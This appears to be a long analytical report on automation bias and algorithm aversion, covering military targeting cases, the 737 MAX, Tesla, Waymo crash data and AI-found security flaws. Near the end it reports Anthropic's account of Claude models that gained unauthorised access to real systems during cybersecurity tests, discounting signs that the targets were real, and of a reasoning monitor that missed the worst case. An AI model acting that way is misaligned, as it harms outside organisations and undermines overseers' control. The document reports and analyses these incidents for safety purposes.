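
The largest experiment on this problem used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds, with part of the aircraft hard or impossible to see.

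In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the topic and practical experience. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI rose and then fell:

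| Background in AI | Predicted chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Near the average (the peak) | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

One interpretation is that people who know least about AI distrust its output (algorithm aversion), those who know slightly more rely on it too much (automation bias), and those who know most calibrate their reliance better.

The curve is real, but its labels are less certain because the measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It shows how willing people were to take advice, not how well they chose when to take it. By this measure, the people who knew most were more reluctant to take the AI's advice than the supposedly averse people who knew least. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly.

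Changing an answer was often sensible, too. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had little to lose by following an adviser.

If the curve describes automation bias, a short introduction to AI might lead a sceptical officer to rely on it too much. The experiment can't establish that, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't teach any of them about AI.

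### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

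| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The researchers call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public. They had expected cadets to be less averse to algorithms, but conclude that the two groups are about equally averse.

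Both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the researchers divided by all 516 trials, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. When they analysed only the wrong-advice trials and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets still made the error about half as often as the public, but both groups made it about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

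The aversion figures have a bigger problem, because they must include many people who had already given the right answer and were agreeing with the AI. If half of the advice was right, as the random assignment should ensure, the cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and kept their answer in 229 of them, or 89%, compared with 90% for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task, which further complicates the comparison. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. As a rough illustration, suppose each group was as accurate in the main rounds, before seeing any advice, as it had been in practice. The cadets would then have already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials where the AI's advice was right. The AI could have corrected them in the other 59, and they would have refused the correction in 30, or about half. The same calculation for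 the public gives 304 refusals in 382 trials, or about 80%.

The main rounds were harder than the practice rounds, so these are not estimates of what happened. But they show that aversion could differ greatly even though 44.4% and 45.1% are nearly identical. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may be the reason, but the cadets may also have needed less advice because they were better at identifying aircraft themselves. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, though five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make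 mistakes. The cadets were mostly American men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly female.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for an officer, but it couldn't improve the cadets' scores here because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one.

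Advice that is wrong half the time is worthless, and a participant who knew the error rate would have ignored all of it. Targeting software with that record would not stay in use for long. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate. An officer who has seen a system get 500 targets right may therefore check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks the tenth aircraft in a 12-minute survey.

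### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

Two older accidents show what can happen in practice. They involved the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, air-defence systems that use conventional automation without machine learning. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can classify a contact as friendly or hostile and fire at it without a human command. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the Army's policy was to prefer letting the system act automatically, while the Navy's was to prefer its sailors' judgement.

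In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required an operator to confirm the engagement, and the operator confirmed it.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance. It blamed human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. Critics also faulted training that relied on "rote drills". This training and the system's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War reportedly left operators "trusting the system without question".

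The operators' belief about the system's accuracy is an inference from their training and conduct. An operator who has only practised confirming quickly, and has seconds to decide from the system's display alone, might press the button without any view of how accurate the system is. The Army's preference for automatic operation made this more likely whatever the operators believed.

A contrasting case is the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was under extreme stress because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

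The West Point study uses this accident as an example of algorithm aversion, citing the 2024 report. According to the study, the crew "rejected this output", but in the 2024 report they apparently failed to recognise the information. Seeing a reading and deciding that it is wrong would be algorithm aversion, but a crew that overlooks or misreads it during a battle may have no opinion of the machine.

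AEGIS can classify an aircraft automatically, or sailors can classify it using the system's data on position, speed and radio signals. Neither account specifies which happened. If AEGIS only displayed the data, the crew had no machine classification to reject.

A 1991 training manual offers some evidence that the Navy doubted part of its equipment. It warns that the device that queries an aircraft's identity may be faulty, and tells sailors who are short of time and get no correct response to assume that the aircraft is an enemy. But the manual came out three years after the Vincennes accident, so it doesn't document what the crew believed. The accident is good evidence that people can override or miss correct data under stress, but only weak evidence that they did so because they underrated a machine.

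### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had written it with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

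*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion as an ordinary intelligence report. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

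One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody has confirmed any of this on the record. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the Pentagon did not answer CNN and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

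If the account is accurate, the analyst over-relied on the chatbot. It is still unclear how capable the analyst believed it was, because someone in a hurry might have skipped the check while knowing that chatbots make mistakes. The officers who prepared the boarding, by contrast, had a document in the usual format and may not have known that AI had any part in it. If so, they were trusting the intelligence service rather than a machine, and training them to resist automation bias would not have helped.

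A chatbot's claim that a cargo contains parts for nuclear weapons needs checking even if the chatbot is good, because such cargoes are rare. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains these parts, and the chatbot recognises every such cargo but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 of every 101 flags will be false.

Such cases may become more common as more staff use these tools. The January 2026 strategy that called for "any lawful use" terms from AI suppliers also aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying their output.

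### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 180, and more than 120 of the dead were reportedly children.

The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base and had once been part of it. Satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and a play area from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone who had examined recent images could have seen that the site's use might have changed.

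Most other details come from unnamed officials. One said in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The UN mission found grounds to believe that a US airstrike had hit the school and that the strike was a war crime. In May the head of Central Command said the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

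The leaks suggest three causes, each of which would need a different remedy. The first is outdated data. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that officials told Bloomberg an American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. If so, even a perfect program relying only on the main database would have recommended the wrong target.

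The second is overtrust. The same officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Expecting software to make a check it doesn't make is capability hype, and of these military cases, this one comes closest to a documented false belief. But the evidence is second-hand, and the officials described the belief only after the strike.

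The third is command policy. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. If the software did flag the intelligence as old and people went ahead anyway, they gave its output too little weight, which fits awkwardly with the claim of overtrust. The two accounts may concern different systems, or different people at Central Command.

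In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, unnamed insiders hold people responsible. The article explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The base at Minab was a fixed site that the military had identified years before. But EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew its recommendation from a list that people had made earlier.

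The number of targets probably made all three problems worse. Planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites the Washington Post. Some of the intelligence for each target was several years old, and nobody has established when the school's location entered the lists.

On the public evidence, outdated data is the best-supported cause, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed long before the strike. The evidence for overtrust and command policy as causes depends on anonymous accounts, and the unpublished inquiry may weigh them differently. Citing Minab as a proven case of automation bias would be premature.

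### Lavender and the acceptable error rate

Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected combatants, raised a similar dispute. According to early reporting, the system generated potential targets and operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. On that account, their approval was close to a formality, and the danger was that they would pass on the system's mistakes.

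Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this account is probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. On that view, the error rate resulted mainly from the commanders' choice, not from operators trusting a machine too much.

In an invented example, software gives each person an accurate probability of being a combatant. A commander allows strikes only on people who score 90% or more. This group has 1,000 people with an average score of 95%, so 50 of them are not combatants. The commander then lowers the limit to 70%, which adds another 1,000 people with an average score of 75%, of whom 250 are not combatants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 5% to 15%, even though the software has not changed and everyone involved may have understood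 its accuracy perfectly.

The two accounts are compatible, since a commander can set a low limit and also leave operators little time to check, but they differ on who was responsible. Better training or more time might have helped if operators were over-relying on Lavender. If commanders had knowingly accepted a high error rate, though, even operators who followed the rules exactly would have approved many wrong targets. The later account comes from a footnote in a study of something else and gives no measured error rate, so the question of responsibility remains open.

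### What a human approver can correct

Armed forces often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. The retired US general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a person had done so at Minab. He may well be right, but a human decision is compatible with all three explanations of the strike. In Lushenko's survey, human oversight also affected how much officers trusted AI, but its value depends on what the overseer can see and do.

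An approver can correct an error if independent evidence reveals it and the approver has time to check that evidence and authority to stop the operation. The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship apparently had all three. The aircraft-spotting experiments also gave participants a way to check the AI, at least in the easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so the West Point researchers left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. Real approvers may often be in the same position as participants in the harder rounds, with no way to tell good advice from bad.

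Adding more approvers doesn't help if they all use the same information. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors will together miss 9%. But if both rely on a database that still lists a school as part of a military base, both will miss that error.

Approvers also see only what the system puts forward, so they can reject a wrong target but can't easily notice a threat the software never flagged or a note in an unconnected system. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A junior officer can't correct a rule that tells staff to treat the software as more accurate than it is. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that errors from such a rule would be the fault of the senior officers who made it, not a sign of operator bias.

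Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The added AI could help, because software can compare the date of every target file with the latest satellite image, which a tired staff with 1,000 targets can't do. But it would have to search the systems where analysts record changes, and staff would need to know which checks it doesn't make. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored earlier warnings, a new alert will also need a rule that blocks the strike until someone has dealt with the alert.

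## How operators of transport, power and computer networks add or remove safeguards

An officer who approves a strike knows when they must decide, even if they have little time. Someone overseeing a power grid or an airliner on autopilot may watch for hours without making a decision, then have to respond to a rare event without warning. Faults in these systems can also spread, so while a wrong X-ray reading harms one patient, a defective update can stop every computer that installs it.

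Operators rely on safeguards such as a second sensor, a limit on what software can change, or a person ready to take over. If they misjudge what a machine can do, they may leave out a safeguard they need or insist on one that does more harm than good.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic evidence that people monitor a system less closely when a machine is also monitoring it. In their 1999 experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

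Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives these averages:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

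The students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth using only if an error on one of the 12 is less than about twice as bad as an ordinary error. That condition may not hold in a control room, where an event that the automation misses could cause a blackout.

The students relied too much on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating its capability doesn't explain their errors well. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

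Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator. Nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators to see whether there was a fire. They later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

Skitka tested whether adding a second person works as a safeguard, and found that 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions made no measurable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

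The participants were students in short sessions, and the second member of each pair also had to do multiplication problems. Even so, a power company that counts a second night-shift operator as an independent check should test whether that person catches what the first one misses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to catch a machine's errors when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, MCAS, a conventional automatic trim system with no machine learning, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

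The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS was meant to counteract this by moving the tailplane to bring the nose down when a vane near the nose showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

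Boeing accepted a single sensor because it rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the trim movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots on the two fatal flights had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were active at once.

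Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, so they could not have trusted it too much. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

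Some beliefs inside Boeing are documented. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In November 2016 the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, told a colleague that the system was "running rampant" in the simulator. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year. The four-second assumption is also documented, but it was a working assumption for certification that individual engineers may not have believed.

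Cost and certification pressure explain the missing pilot training on the Boeing 737 MAX better than hype does. A false belief, mainly about how quickly pilots would rescue the aircraft, may have contributed to the choice of a single sensor. By December 2018, the FAA's own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the system. The FAA judged the risk acceptable while Boeing worked on a fix, and let the MAX keep flying.

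When the FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020, it required simulator training and a version of MCAS that compares both sensors and activates only once per event. Boeing has traditionally designed its aircraft to give the pilot final authority. Kahn and colleagues recommend that manufacturers justify any departure from such a design philosophy and explain it clearly to existing users.

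### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's drivers knew about the automation in their cars, but its names may have led some to expect too much of it. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed. A more advanced option was long sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Tesla had evidence that its cars could do less than its marketing suggested. A 2016 promotional video opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A senior Tesla engineer later testified that the company had made the video to show what was possible rather than what customers could buy at the time. Anyone who took the video literally would have overestimated the cars, but the testimony makes it hard to argue that the engineers who made it also overestimated them.

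For years, Tesla checked that drivers were attentive mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can easily apply while looking elsewhere. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that the company had rejected eye tracking partly because of its cost. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the company had rejected it because it was ineffective. Either reason would lead to the same design, so the design alone can't show which is true.

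The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, examined nearly 1,000 crashes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. NHTSA opened an investigation into the update four months later. In October 2025 it opened another into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after reports of cars running red lights.

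Juries have divided the blame differently. Two California juries found in Tesla's favour in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the company 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed one person and badly injured another. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver was also pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's braking. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

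The driver in that case said he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was ahead. This is one of the clearest documented cases of an operator overestimating a system, although he described the belief only after the crash, when he had a reason to shift some of the blame.

In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" deceptively. The state threatened to suspend its sales, and by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. A more accurate name may help new buyers, but months of driving without an incident also give people a reason to stop watching the road, which a new name won't change.

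### Waymo's crash rates

Robotaxis have no driver to become inattentive, so the question is whether the car drives better than the person it replaces. The largest American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

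| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The comparison counts every crash that meets these definitions, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

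Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The other two human rates are not adjusted for underreporting.

The "human driver" in this comparison is an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars. A careful driver in a new car would be a harder standard to meet. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

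Waymo published these results itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government, and it lets researchers download the data. Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind the figures was peer-reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that file such reports. This method needs no mileage figures and can't measure how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

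Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by city and type of crash. Its injury crash rate was 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The results also leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz adds that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that such comparisons depend on the human benchmark, the geography and the operating conditions.

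Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet half as deadly would still cause three or more about one time in five by chance.

Crash statistics also leave out some kinds of harm. A Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Delays like this rarely appear in the data that companies must report, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026).

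An official who knew these figures and still insisted that robotaxis cannot match human drivers in Phoenix would be in capability denial, though it would be reasonable to doubt that they can match them in Minneapolis in January.

### What refusal costs a city

Cities have made different decisions about driverless taxis. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026. Popa (2026) reported in June, in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, that opposition from the mayor, the taxi industry and labour unions had kept the company out of New York. It was then operating in 10 other American cities. On 12 November, a committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis, according to Bash (2026) in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

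The Minneapolis City Council passed rules requiring a human safety monitor in every robotaxi, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them as a back-door ban. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. Supporters mainly wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). One of them, Robin Wonsley, also spoke of "economic and physical dangers". Drivers' unions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also warned of economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

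A councillor can accept all of Waymo's figures and still vote to protect drivers' incomes. That choice has a price in injuries, which the figures make it possible to estimate. Suppose a city turns away a fleet that would drive a million miles a week, or 52 million a year, and each of those miles would have replaced one driven by a person. At the average rates for Waymo's five areas, the refusal costs

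52 × (0.21 − 0.01) ≈ 10

crashes with serious injuries or deaths each year, and about 160 crashes with any injury. With Phoenix's rates the first figure is about 5, and with San Francisco's about 19. Waymo made a similar estimate for its whole fleet earlier in the year. At 4 million miles a week, it put the benefit at one serious-injury crash prevented about every eight days.

The benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic. If half of the fleet's miles replaced human driving, and the rest replaced bus trips or were trips people would not otherwise have made, the city would avoid about 63 injury crashes a year instead of 160. The fleet would cause a net increase in injury crashes if more than about 82% of its miles were added traffic. This threshold depends on the share of the fleet's own miles that replace human driving, although Waymo describes it as a rise of over 80% in total traffic.

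Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which modelled the choice between deploying slightly better cars early and waiting years for much better ones. In the model, early deployment prevented more harm. This supports starting before the technology is perfect, but a city still needs evidence that the cars are better under its own conditions.

Another reason to expand gradually is that a faulty update can affect every car in a fleet, while a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby. A city could begin with a small number of cars, require reports of blocked emergency vehicles as well as crashes, and add winter driving after a supervised trial. In the example, a year's delay would result in about ten more serious crashes, so the trial would be justified only if its results could change the decision.

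### When AI finds the flaws

A city that underestimates robotaxis loses their benefits. An organisation that underestimates how much AI can help attackers may go without protection it needs, like the hospital with the prescribing assistant.

By autumn 2026 AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. In November the start-up Calif said it had used AI to help uncover another in Java, which many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a security update, and the US government urged organisations to install it. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe companies and institutions racing to fix such flaws before attackers could use them.

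Installing a fix quickly can itself cause an outage, and November brought several prominent ones:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix, which contributed to a failed server upgrade |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
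| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

The FAA's malfunction halted takeoffs across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

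The link to AI is clearest at the NSA, but even there it is indirect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that fixes installed after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". If he is right, AI helped to find a flaw, people rushed to repair it, and the repair caused the outage. The rush was not necessarily a mistake, because leaving the flaw open might have been worse.

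A power company faces the same choice in a harder form, because it can't easily shut down a control system to install an update. Suppose that installing a fix immediately carries a 2% chance of an outage costing 1,000. Ten days of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%, which saves 15 on average. During those ten days, however, an attacker might use the flaw, at a cost of 10,000. Testing is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a successful attack is below

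15 / (10 × 10,000) = 0.00015

or about one in 6,700. A manager who thinks attackers need weeks of expert work to exploit a new flaw might put the chance at one in 20,000 and decide to test. If AI lets attackers do it in hours and the true chance is one in 2,000, the wait costs 50 to save 15. A manager who overrates the attackers makes the opposite mistake and risks an outage for too little benefit.

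Although these numbers are invented, waiting to install a fix is dangerous. A Google report in November described criminals using AI to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Companies that cannot install a fix at once can still disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet or restrict who can reach it. Both measures are easier if someone has already listed the system's connections.

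### Tests that reached real systems

Even an AI company can be wrong about what its systems are connected to. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

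Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that some of the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. The research organisation METR is to carry out an independent investigation.

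Anthropic was running the tests because it took its models' hacking abilities seriously, and nothing in this account attributes the incidents to capability denial. The tests were meant to be isolated from the internet, but the isolation did not work. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if it had.

The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

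Anthropic then checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. An operator could avoid that weakness with a network block that works the same way whatever the model writes. The operator would still need to confirm that the block is on by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

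### Guidance for industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

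SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* summarises the guidance's four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the particular use, set rules and assign responsibilities for governing it, and build safety and security into the systems that contain it. The second principle guards against hype because operators must have a reason for using AI before they install it. The others also help when managers underrate the system, because someone has to examine what could go wrong even with a tool that seems minor.

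CISA accepts that AI can make infrastructure more efficient and improve decisions, but warns that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. A model drifts when it gets worse because the equipment or its surroundings have changed since its training. For example, a model that has learned the normal vibration of a pump may raise false alarms after engineers replace the bearings, or fail to recognise a new fault. Its score on the day of purchase is a poor guide to how it will perform after such changes, so the operator has to keep comparing its output with what happens to the pump.

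Operators may start bypassing a safeguard because it is convenient. Suppose a grid company uses AI to recommend how to route power around a damaged line, and an engineer checks each recommendation. After a year without a serious error, managers let the software operate the switches directly. If they also remove the engineer's check, they give up a safeguard because of a record that the engineer helped to produce. The company can't tell how well the software works alone unless it knows how many errors the engineer corrected that year.

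The company could keep a separate protective device that disconnects a line when the current exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the software recommends. Power engineers were using such devices long before AI. The software must not be able to change the limit or switch the device off, and the company has to test that as well.

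## How to match trust to measured performance

To decide how far to rely on its software's advice, a grid company needs to measure how good that advice is before the purchase, in daily use and after each update. Testing whether the software can switch off a protective device doesn't measure this. Some ways of using measurements of the advice reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, while others reduce one and increase the other.

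### Local tests and silent trials

A hospital can start by running the software on its own recent X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and comparing the results with a pass mark it set beforehand. This can correct both underestimates and overestimates of the software, because the result applies to the hospital's own task and patients.

The test needs enough abnormal cases, which may be scarce. To estimate a sensitivity of p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

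n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

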